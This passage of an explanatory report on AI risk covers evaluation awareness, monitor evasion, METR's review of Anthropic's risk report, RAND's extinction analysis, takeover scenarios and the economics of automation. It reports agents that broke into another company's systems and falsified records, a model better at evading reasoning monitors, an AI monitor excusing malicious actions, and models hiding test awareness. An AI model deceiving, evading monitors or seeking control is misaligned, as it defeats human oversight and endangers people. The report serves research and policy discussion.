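That calculation may be too pessimistic, because a model may mention that it could be in a test and then do what it would have done anyway. It may also suspect a test during real work and behave well there too. But if it suspects a test without mentioning it, even the 40 remaining scenarios would be less informative than they look.

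Suspecting that its situation isn't real could also make an AI behave worse. In the four incidents Anthropic investigated, testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, when it was connected to the open internet. An agent that wrongly believes nothing around it is real could do serious harm without meaning to.

Researchers can look for the internal activity associated with a model recognising that it is being tested, suppress it, and see whether the model behaves differently. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, misbehaviour rose in some tests. This method is more informative than counting how often a model mentions being tested, but it works only if the researchers have found the right activity.

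Companies can also monitor agents during real work, usually by having another AI read their actions and written reasoning, but this too is getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. OpenAI reports that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*.

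AI monitors can also be too lenient. METR relied heavily on OpenAI's models to analyse the Hugging Face transcripts, and one analysis failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. METR saw no sign that the model had done this on purpose, but even an unintentional tendency to excuse another model's behaviour could hide a problem.

### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

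Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the period up to mid-July, gives the company's latest overall argument for the safety of its models. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. It argues that the models probably don't have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across all their behaviour is very unlikely, and that monitoring would probably catch most lesser problems. It lists, among other limitations, that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models might recognise when they are being tested more often than Anthropic believes.

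METR responded in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of alignment training or safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They based the review only on Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

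Jurkovic and colleagues therefore agree with Anthropic's rating but reject much of the reasoning behind it. The difference matters because a safety argument based on alignment might still hold for a stronger model, but one based on limited capability gets weaker with each release. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) suggests that this may already be happening. METR agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

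### Evidence about systems smarter than their testers

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), METR investigator Ajeya Cotra points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI would try to escape human control. A company may report excellent scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training merely taught the model to do well on them. Cotra wants companies and outside researchers to publish far more of the raw evidence so that other scientists can check the conclusions.

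Low rates of misbehaviour in tests are least likely to carry over if the model could tell it was being tested, or if it was too weak to gain anything by misbehaving. A model's written reasoning will be useful only while it stays readable and reflects what the model does.

Methods that work even when a model is hiding something are more promising. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic secretly trained a model to have an unwanted goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which could not examine the model's training data or internal workings, failed. If teams could still find planted goals in models more capable than themselves, developers would have reason to trust the same methods to find goals that arise by accident in training, though those might be harder to find than planted ones.

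Another approach is to give a strong model a weaker supervisor. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 then performed about as well as GPT-3.5, far better than its supervisor. A strong model can therefore sometimes work out what a weak supervisor meant despite the supervisor's mistakes. Unlike GPT-4, however, a misaligned superintelligence would have a reason to exploit those mistakes.

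Understanding the causes of past failures would help most. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents and have independent researchers trace the worst ones to the training that produced them. If researchers knew which kinds of training produced the conduct at Hugging Face, they could predict how the next model would behave and check the prediction against its real work. A method that kept predicting correctly through several large jumps in capability would deserve more trust than any single low score.

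Testers can give an AI system a fake opportunity to seize power, but a system cleverer than they are might recognize that it is fake, and they can't safely offer a real one. Developers would therefore have to infer how the system would act if given a real opportunity from how it had acted in other situations.

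## Whether an AI could kill all humans

An AI that wanted everyone dead, or didn't care whether people lived, would still need the means to kill them. MIRI's argument explains why a superintelligence might have either attitude. Researchers can study separately whether it could kill everyone, without knowing what it would want. The standard is high, because a plan that killed almost everyone would fall short of extinction.

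### RAND's attempt to find a way

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025) tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, wrote it with an engineer and a mathematician, and described the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team tried to disprove the hypothesis by examining nuclear war, disease and deliberate heating of the climate. They did not count a collapse of society with survivors as extinction.

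Some researchers found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, they could not hit everyone, contaminate all the farmland or produce as much ash as the meteor that killed the dinosaurs.

Disease was harder to dismiss. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000, it would have to kill all but one person in every 1.6 million. The 800,000 survivors would be scattered, with about five in a town of 50,000, which would make recovery harder. But that figure also assumes that the disease reaches everybody, when many communities would cut themselves off as soon as they heard of it. Vermeer's team saw those communities as the main obstacle to extinction. The team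 could not determine whether extinction was likely in this scenario but could not rule it out, according to passages from the report in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

Ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable, even if only near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and the team concluded that enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. They called this a true extinction threat that could refute their hypothesis, though they were unsure what part AI would play.

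The hypothesis therefore survived partly because it included the word "conclusively". Vermeer himself writes that it is not absurd to say AI could one day kill everyone.

In his team's analysis, an AI would need to meet four conditions to kill all humans. It would have to aim at extinction, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade or deceive people well enough to get their help and avoid detection, and keep operating without human maintainers.

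Current systems are far from having all four. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that today's AI can't cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). AI would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, reaching real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had crude versions of some of these abilities, since they broke into another company's systems and falsified records, but they could not have kept a power station running.

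The requirement that an AI must aim at extinction is the most doubtful of the four. Vermeer's team thought that none of their scenarios could happen by accident. That is reasonable while people run most industry and can shut down a factory that is poisoning them, but less so if machines already control the factories. The waste heat in MIRI's example would kill people without the AI aiming to. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention, adaptation and survival would all fail, not just describe severe disruption.

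### Threats that nobody has listed

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that warns about dangers to humanity's survival, argues in its reply, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, that nothing would confine an advanced AI to three familiar threats. The group also considers RAND's method poor because its researchers tried to predict the plans of something much cleverer than themselves.

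A reader answered that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, and asked for one concrete strategy that RAND had missed. The Observatory's response named no new weapon. This is a weakness in the objection, because however many methods researchers ruled out, there might always be another, so no research could count against it. The objection is a good reason not to treat RAND's study as proof of safety, but it isn't evidence that RAND missed a method.

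The Observatory has a better argument, which is that an AI could take control first and kill everyone later. Conquerors seldom kill everyone, because they only have to break the other side's ability to resist. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. That death toll understates what the conquest took, since a large army had already overrun much of the country. Isolated communities would defeat a sudden attack, but they would be much less of an obstacle to an AI that was already in control and could spend decades looking for them. *AI 2027* follows this order, with humans losing control in 2027 and dying in 2030.

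Taking control might not require superintelligence. An older essay, *AI could defeat all of us combined*, argued that AIs with roughly human abilities could win if they outnumbered people, had more resources and worked together.

The reader complained that the Observatory had changed the question, and RAND did deliberately ask a narrower one. Its study suggests that an AI would find it very hard to kill everyone while people still ran the world, but it provides much less evidence about an AI that had already taken over.

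### The people who keep the machines running

Killing all humans by any method, even one nobody has thought of, would leave an AI without human help. If everyone died today, the machines would soon stop too. RAND's researchers wrote that the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down". Power stations need fuel and repairs. Chips fail, and the factories that make replacements rely on extremely complex machines from the Dutch company ASML, which Jones cites as an example of a weak link. An AI with long-term goals would therefore defeat its own purposes by killing the people who maintain it. One that didn't mind being destroyed would probably stop working before it reached the last survivors.

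Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposes treating the end of AI's dependence on humans as a separate milestone, reached when a population of AIs could survive and grow indefinitely without people. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she describes AI systems with their own mines, factories, chip plants and robots. If a plague killed every human, these systems could keep the power on, repair whatever broke and continue expanding.

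Cotra thinks AI could plausibly become self-sufficient within 5 to 10 years of January 2026. According to PulseAugur's *AI experts clash on timeline for self-sufficient AI*, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who debated her in *Asterisk*, suggests it could take 50 years or longer. He points to the slow progress of robots and self-driving cars. They disagree mainly about physical work, as Bayesian Investor and Jones do when they forecast economic growth.

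Prosperity would also require robots that mine copper, build houses and repair power lines, and those robots would make an AI less dependent on people. Rodriguez, summarising Kokotajlo's views, writes that whoever first builds a robot economy run by superintelligence would gain enormous economic and military advantages, so the pressure to build one would be intense. Kokotajlo expects takeover and extinction to follow by default.

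An AI could become self-sufficient before the economy was fully automated. It would need machines for the tasks that keep it running, but not for teaching children or nursing the sick. Those machines also wouldn't have to be as cheap as human workers. Few people would hire a robot electrician that cost three times as much as a human one, but it could still keep a data centre working after everyone had died. So extinction could become feasible while many people still had jobs and before the largest gains in income.

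Self-sufficiency is harder in another respect, because the AI has to do every essential job itself, while a rich economy can leave a few rare repairs to human specialists. If one step in making chips still required people, it would slow economic growth, but it would also give the AI a reason to keep people alive.

The protection is limited, because an AI might stockpile spare parts and learn the missing step before they ran out, or keep people at work until it could replace them. Rodriguez describes a possible intermediate stage in which superintelligences coach unskilled workers through construction jobs over their phones. People doing this work under an AI's control would be useful to it but no longer in charge.

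### Why harm can come before the benefits

Jones argues that weak links, which delay the benefits of AI, may make its dangers arrive sooner. An attacker may need to break only one of them to damage the whole economy. In Jones's example, a criminal could use an AI with superhuman software skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

If software became free, output would rise by only a few per cent under Jones and Tonetti's formula. But an attacker with superhuman skill at software could stop payments or electricity, which nearly every other task depends on. Society could therefore face serious AI attacks years before AI makes it much richer.

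Jones's argument works well for catastrophes with survivors, but less well for extinction, because an attacker trying to kill everyone needs every step to succeed. In RAND's analysis, an AI would need all four capabilities, and would have to reach every isolated community and continue after society has collapsed. An AI that could cause a terrible disaster by exploiting a single weakness might still be far from able to kill everyone.

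### Catastrophes with survivors

Axios notes that people use "doom" for several different outcomes. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. The table uses their definitions and adds recoverable catastrophe for comparison. The last column follows from the dependence on human labour described above.

| Outcome | What happens to people | Would the AI have to manage without human workers? |
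|---|---|---|
| Recoverable catastrophe | Many may die, but the survivors can rebuild and still govern themselves | No |
| Irreversible collapse | Some may live on, but humanity can never restore a viable civilisation | No |
| Permanent disempowerment | People may be numerous and even rich, but have no real say over the future and no way to regain it | No |
| Extinction | Nobody is left | Yes, if it is to outlast them |

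An AI could therefore cause any of the first three outcomes with less robotics than it would need to survive human extinction. A collapse would probably also shut down a present-day AI, so the survivors would face hunger and disease but no further attacks from the AI.

RAND's researchers warned that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so humanity could still go extinct even if enough people survived at first. Nidhi Kalra, also of RAND, is more hopeful, and in The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet* she points to humanity's resilience over millions of years. That record is good evidence that humans can survive ice ages and plagues, but an AI could change its plan in response to how people were surviving.

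### Defences and warning signs

Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most powerful heat-trapping gases, better pandemic surveillance and more research on AI safety. The first three would help whether the threat came from an AI, a government or a terrorist. He opposes shutting down AI development because people greatly value its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. The Observatory considers his opposition irresponsible, since RAND's own report took seriously the risk that an AI could deceive the people with authority over nuclear weapons.

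Robots may need separate rules. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) warns that an attacker could take control of millions of robots with a single software update. The ability to move anywhere and handle anything makes a robot both more useful and more dangerous than a robot vacuum cleaner. The paper suggests building specialised robots where possible, installing updates only through a cable at an authorised charging station, and giving human controllers a secure way to intervene. It also suggests that governments could ban fully autonomous operations that make and deliver hazardous materials, unless the benefits justify the extreme risk.

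Such a ban would keep a person in the chain, but it would reduce output somewhat and give companies a financial reason to lobby against it. Vermeer and colleagues add that if robots take over repair work, there may be too few trained people to restore services after an attack. To keep those skills, a country would have to pay for training it no longer needed day to day.

To test how officials might respond, RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) also ran an exercise four times with people playing the American president's senior security advisers. The players faced a huge cyberattack from an unknown source. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it. Their preferred responses depended on whom they blamed, and a response suited to an attack by China made no sense against a rogue AI. They wanted faster ways to identify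 the attacker, backup systems for communications and essential services, and a plan written before the crisis. Many thought that by this stage an effective response might be nearly impossible. The exercise shows gaps in preparation but not how likely such an attack is, because the designers decided in advance that the agents would spread.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, would start by limiting what each AI can access and what it has permission to do. They warn of a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough ability and access to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong. They think society will probably reach this state unless it manages the pressure to give AI more access. A perfectly aligned system could still malfunction, so even perfect alignment would not remove the danger.

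Resilience may determine whether anyone survives a catastrophe, as it would for the isolated communities in RAND's disease scenario. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) objects that resilience is no use once everyone is dead, but that applies only after extinction.

RAND's four requirements can also serve as warning signs. AI companies can test for deception and for unauthorised access to physical systems, though a model that recognises the test may hide what it can do. Independence from human labour is harder to hide, because it requires mines, power stations and factories. Governments could ask the operators of chip plants and power grids which repairs still need a person, and how long their sites would run with nobody there. If that time rose from days to years across the whole supply chain, people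 would no longer be protected by AI's need for their labour, which alignment tests do not measure.

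## Who would receive the income when machines do the work

Most people have an income because their labour is needed, and that same need would make it hard for an AI to dispense with them. Jones notes that labour has been the main asset many people can exchange for what they consume. If machines did all the work, an economy could produce ten times as much food, housing and medicine. Someone with no job, shares or savings could still afford none of it, because falling prices help only people who have some income.

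The labour share is the part of national income paid to workers rather than to owners of capital. In the United States it fell from 67.8% to 58.4% between 1987 and 2019, according to *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026). Wages can still rise when the share falls, as long as total income grows fast enough.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units of output, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners of capital. If output grows tenfold and the labour share falls to 5%, workers receive 50, a sixth less than before, and owners receive 950. A 10% tax on capital income would raise 95, far more than the 10 that workers lost. In the table, the labour share stays at 5% and only the amount of growth changes.

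| Output after automation | Total wages | Capital income | Tax on capital income needed to bring workers back to 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 7.5 | 142.5 | 37% |
| 200 | 10 | 190 | 26% |
| 500 | 25 | 475 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 950 | 1% |

Replacing lost wages is easy if automation makes the economy enormously richer and hard if it mostly replaces workers without raising output much. These calculations assume that the tax doesn't discourage investment. They also treat workers as one group, but a person who loses a job loses all of that wage, even if total wages fall by only a sixth.

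In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, workers' share of income falls from 60% to 45% by 2030 (Axios, *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026). GDP is also 32% higher than it would be without AI, so total pay is only about 1% lower, and owners of capital receive all the extra income.

### When wages would fall

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) describes work as a collection of tasks that differ in how much computing a machine needs to do them. As machines take over harder tasks, the economy becomes more productive, which raises the value of the tasks left to people. But displaced workers crowd into those tasks, which pushes wages down. Investment in machines helps workers because it makes human labour relatively scarce. Wages therefore depend on whether companies build machines as quickly as they find new uses for them.

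If there are too few machines for all the tasks that machines could do, people have to do some of those tasks as well. Competition then holds everyone's wage down to what it costs to use a machine for the same work. With the stock of machines that Korinek and Suh start from, this would happen once machines could do 82% of tasks, up from 61% at the outset. On their figures, wages would fall to about 36% of their starting level, even though only people could do the remaining 18% of tasks.

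| Scenario | Progress of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year and never finish | Rise along with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
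| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail of hard ones remains | Collapse, then start to recover after about 9 years |

In the baseline AGI scenario, output eventually grows by 18% a year even though wages have collapsed. In *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future*, Korinek (2023) gave each of the first three scenarios a probability of more than 10%. The model doesn't predict their dates. Korinek and Suh took the 5 and 20 years from Geoffrey Hinton's guess about when AGI might arrive.

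Some of their variations are worse for workers. If 10% of income goes to minerals or other resources in fixed supply, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. If workers differ in skill, a shrinking group of stars may earn more and more while most people's labour loses its value. But wages could keep growing if society reserved enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges.

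Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a more reassuring result, in which the labour share still falls towards zero but total wages end up higher than before AGI. He argues that workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce, so employers outside it would have to pay them at least that much. This holds only if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. Restrepo acknowledges that if production also needs land or energy, people in the zone would have to compete with AI companies for them.

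The two models are more similar than they appear, since neither implies that wages will stay at today's level, which depends on the machines people already use. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages fall to what people could produce with no machines at all. Restrepo compares an economy with AGI to an earlier one that had no compute.

Another hope is that people will keep paying for things because a person provides them. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas expects spending to move to a "relational sector", where the human is part of the product, much as 40% of American workers once moved off farms. If output grew tenfold, customers would have to spend only 6% of it on human work to keep total wages unchanged, but 60% to keep labour's share of income unchanged. The economist Philip Trammell examines human-made goods in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* and thinks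 labour's share would probably still approach zero.

### Whether owners would pull further ahead

Trammell had already set off a wide debate about inequality with *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay he wrote with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The essay starts from the French economist Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn better returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. A third hammer adds little when a worker has only two hands, so as the rich accumulated capital, its returns fell and wages rose. Robots that can work without people would remove this check on inequality.

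The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The wealthiest 1% of households own 54% of those shares, and the poorer half own 1%. The poorer half hold about half of their wealth in housing, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to an automated factory. If all income came from capital, and everyone owned the same mix of it, income would be as unequal as wealth is now, with a Gini coefficient of 0.75. The highest on record for any country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

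The gap would then keep growing if some people continued to save more or earn higher returns than others. If two families start with equal fortunes, and one fortune grows by 10% a year and the other by 8%, the first will be 2.5 times as large as the second after 50 years. Trammell and Patel conclude that a global tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes, would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality.

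In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) argues that it is too hasty to assume that labour would earn nothing, and that capital's share of income could instead rise to 70% or 80% and stop. For it to reach 100% while labour is still worth something, investors must always find it worthwhile to build another machine. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return, new machines have to earn 33% a year however many already exist. Rapid progress makes that return harder to earn because it makes last year's machines obsolete. If workers kept even 20% of an economy that had grown tenfold, their total pay would more than triple.

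Albrecht also warns that a tax on capital could hurt workers during the transition. If savers insist on earning 4% after tax, then under a 20% tax an investment has to earn 5% before tax. Nobody builds the machines that would have earned 4.5%, so output and wages are lower. A worldwide tax would stop owners from moving their money abroad but not from saving less.

This is a good reason to be careful with high tax rates while most people still live on wages. It matters less as the labour share falls, and households can still be better off overall if the government gives them the revenue. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a very small tax would support everyone in such a rich economy, if someone could still enforce it.

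Mowshowitz wouldn't mind other people owning galaxies if he had a thousand times what he has now, though he accepts that great wealth can buy political power. He mainly objects that the debate assumes human owners would keep their property. If AIs were allowed to own things and invested better than people, they would gradually acquire everything.

### Taxes, funds and dividends

Governments would need a way to fund a citizens' dividend. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, recommend different taxes at different stages. In the first stage, when labour loses its importance but people still do most of the consuming, they recommend relying mainly on consumption taxes. A permanent 25% consumption tax has the same effect as a 20% wage tax combined with a one-off 20% tax on existing wealth, and it doesn't discourage saving.

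Later, AI systems might use a growing share of resources for purposes that don't benefit people. A consumption tax would miss those resources, so Korinek and Lockwood would tax the AIs' capital directly. They compare this to harvesting, because a government that takes too much now leaves less capital to grow. In their simplest model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, often estimated at around 4%.

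| Way of raising the money | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption tax | Reaches existing wealth without discouraging saving | Leaves ownership as concentrated as before |
| Tax on capital or its income | Raises more as the labour share falls | Owners can invest abroad or save less |
| Tax on compute or robots | Falls directly on the machines that replace workers | Discourages useful investment while people still benefit from it |
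| Tax on land and other natural resources | Nobody can move the land or make less of it | These resources receive only about 5% of world income |
| Public ownership fund | Pays more if AI succeeds, without a new tax | The state has to build it up in advance |
| Shares in AI firms for every citizen | Spreads ownership as well as income | People in need may sell their shares |
| Windfall clause, a company's promise to share exceptional profits | Companies can sign one now | It is voluntary |

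Trammell and Patel prefer taxing capital to taxing consumption because they want to spread ownership, and the power that comes with it. They would tax large inheritances most, since people seem to care less about what they leave behind than about what they will spend themselves.

Redistributing the income would not necessarily slow the loss of jobs. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a tax on profits doesn't change how many tasks a firm automates, because the choice that earns most before the tax still earns most after it. Unconditional payments to workers don't change it either. This is an advantage if a government only wants to share the gains, but to reduce layoffs it would have to charge firms for each task they automate.

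Rapid growth would make it easier for owners of capital to escape a national tax. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If returns are 5% a year and the investor puts all new money in the lower-tax country, it takes most of a decade for that country to hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the other. With returns of 100%, it takes less than a year. A country that attracted enough of this investment could also outgrow the others and ignore their sanctions.

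An ownership fund would have to be very large. Plan A's dividend begins at $25,000 a year, and paying that to 340 million Americans would cost $8.5 trillion annually. At a 5% return, this would require a fund of $170 trillion, more than five times the country's present annual output. At a 20% return, $42.5 trillion would be enough. A state could buy shares in companies gradually or collect company taxes in shares rather than cash, but it could hardly start after most people had lost their wages.

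Smaller measures could help in the meantime. Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends trials of job training and of wage insurance, which makes up part of the loss when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. Anthropic proposes longer unemployment insurance, according to Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*. Under its proposal, if unemployment passed historical peaks, the payments would gradually become a universal basic income funded by taxes on consumption, capital gains and the use of AI. Anthropic would owe some of these taxes itself. Korinek suggests starting with a small basic income that governments could increase when necessary.

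### What cash payments have done so far

Alaska has the best-known example of a citizens' dividend. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly share, usually between $1,000 and $2,000, of the earnings of a fund built from oil revenue. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu, 2022) compared Alaska with a weighted combination of other states with similar trends before the payments began. It found no effect on the share of people in work, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points.

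Alaska's dividend may have led some people to work less while creating jobs in the local businesses where others spent the money. In a fully automated economy, that spending would mostly pay for work done by machines. The dividend has lasted for decades but is still politically vulnerable. Since 2016, the state's politicians have repeatedly paid less than the traditional formula would give, partly to fund public services.

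OpenResearch, a non-profit backed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tested larger payments. It recruited 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 with low or moderate incomes in Texas and Illinois. A random 1,000 received $1,000 a month for three years, and the rest received $50 a month for comparison. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Eva Vivalt and colleagues, 2024) found that the larger payment reduced employment by about two percentage points and work by about 1.3 hours a week. Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure, and their income excluding the payments was about $1,500 a year lower than the comparison group's. The payments also reduced stress, but that benefit faded after the first year.

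Because the trial chose recipients at random, it is strong evidence that $12,000 a year doesn't make most people stop working. In a world with hardly any jobs, people would have no work to give up, and the worry would be that they had no wage to return to if the payments stopped. The trial's participants lived among people who worked, and knew that the money would end after three years. Neither the trial nor Alaska's dividend can show how a whole society would live on a permanent dividend, or whether governments would keep paying it.

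### Young workers in 2026

If AI is starting to replace people, the first signs may appear among young workers, because firms can stop hiring without dismissing anyone. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Their earlier study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), used records from the payroll company ADP and found a relative decline of 13%.

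Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but the total number of workers has not discernibly fallen, according to the Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026). Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026).

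The Canadian result suggests that something else explains at least part of the decline there. Interest rates, for instance, rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, and many firms cut back on hiring. The American gap is large enough to take seriously, but all three studies describe economies in which nearly everyone who wants a job still has one, so they can't show whether wages would collapse if machines could do 82% of tasks. They can still help governments decide whom to help first.

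### What money may not fix

The philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal argues that AI cannot end scarcity. Some goods are certainly limited, however many robots there are. Trammell and Patel point out that more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana cost as much as a typical American house, so land in general is not scarce. People pay to be near other people or a particular beach. If everyone in a city received the same dividend, they would bid against one another for homes on the same streets, and much of the money would go to landlords. A land tax could recover some of it, which makes the tax more useful than land's small share of income suggests.

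Status would still be limited because it depends on rank. Even if machines gave everyone a better house, only a tenth of people could be in the top tenth. People who mainly want to be ahead of others would be no more satisfied in an economy ten times as rich, and a few might be less satisfied if they could no longer move up through work.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) quotes John Maynard Keynes's worry in 1930 that humanity, once freed from scarcity, would be "deprived of its traditional purpose". Restrepo puts this worry in economic terms, saying that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped today, but that after AGI "we would not be missed". Jones is more relaxed. He says that people naturally work less as they get richer, citing retirement as an example, and expects them to value art, music and sport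 that involve other people.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would be left if effort became unnecessary in leisure too. A pill might replace exercise, and an AI might choose people's clothes, or even raise their children, better than they could. He suggests that life could still contain pleasure, rich experience, activities people enjoy for their own sake, and goals they set themselves, as players do in a game. Some traditions and relationships also require a person to take part, as when someone has promised to visit a friend and can't send a robot instead.

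Retirement is some evidence that people can live well without a job, but most retirees spent decades working first and live in a society that still needs workers. If work turned out to have benefits that people overlook when choosing how to spend their time, governments could subsidise jobs instead of paying everyone unconditionally. Korinek and Lockwood cite research that supports tying payments to work only if such overlooked benefits exist.

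Countries that own little AI may stop catching up with richer ones. Poor countries have caught up partly by importing equipment that made their workers more productive, but Trammell and Patel expect this to slow or stop once labour adds little to output. Differences in wealth between countries would then roughly match differences in their initial capital per person. Natural resources would help only a few countries, and foreigners own about half of South Africa's. O'Neill and colleagues add that AI already relies on poorly paid data work in poorer countries, while a few companies in rich ones keep most of the value.

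Cheap medicine and free AI advice could still make people in those countries much better off, but an American dividend would not reach them. A poor country could buy shares in AI companies now, if it had money to spare, or demand a share of the profits in return for minerals or land for data centres. Otherwise its people would depend on the generosity of foreign governments that don't need their votes or their work.

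### What a successful adjustment would have to include

Governments would need new sources of revenue before wages collapsed. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which 60 goes to wages, and the government taxes wages at 30% and capital income at 15%. It collects 24. If output rose by half and the labour share fell to 5%, the government would still collect about 24, but workers would have lost 52.5 in wages. After funding the same schools and hospitals, it would have almost nothing left to support the people who had lost their incomes.

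When machines do the work, a country would need a tax on their owners' income or spending, an agreement with other countries to stop owners from moving capital abroad to avoid it, and a payment system that could grow quickly as jobs disappeared. Broad ownership of AI companies would make the payments less dependent on each year's budget. Some of the money would have to go to people in other countries. Because people living on a dividend couldn't threaten to strike, they would need courts and elections that could still force the machines' owners to pay.

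## Whether companies and governments can slow the race

Governments would need time to prepare for a collapse in wages, and researchers need time to work on alignment. Slowing AI development would give them that time, but a company or country that slows down alone may fall behind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Elon Musk has indicated he is in the race to superintelligence because he believes it would go ahead without him. Scher and his co-authors, who work at MIRI, think other developers who fear catastrophe are stuck in the same position.

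### Why each side keeps racing

A developer that races keeps most of the benefit of being ahead, while everyone bears the risk of losing control. Suppose countries A and B compete for a prize worth 100. If they go at the same speed, each gets 50. If only one races, it gets 90 and the other gets 10. A catastrophe leaves both with nothing. The table shows each country's average payoff under two views of how dangerous racing is. The numbers are invented, and the percentages are the chances of catastrophe.

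| Choices | Racing is moderately dangerous | Racing is very dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 47.5 each (5%) | 47.5 each (5%) |
| A races, B slows down | 76.5 for A, 8.5 for B (15%) | 45 for A, 5 for B (50%) |
| Both race | 35 each (30%) | 10 each (80%) |

If racing is moderately dangerous, A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 76.5 instead of 47.5 if B slows down, and 35 instead of 8.5 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and each gets 35, although each would get 47.5 if both slowed down.

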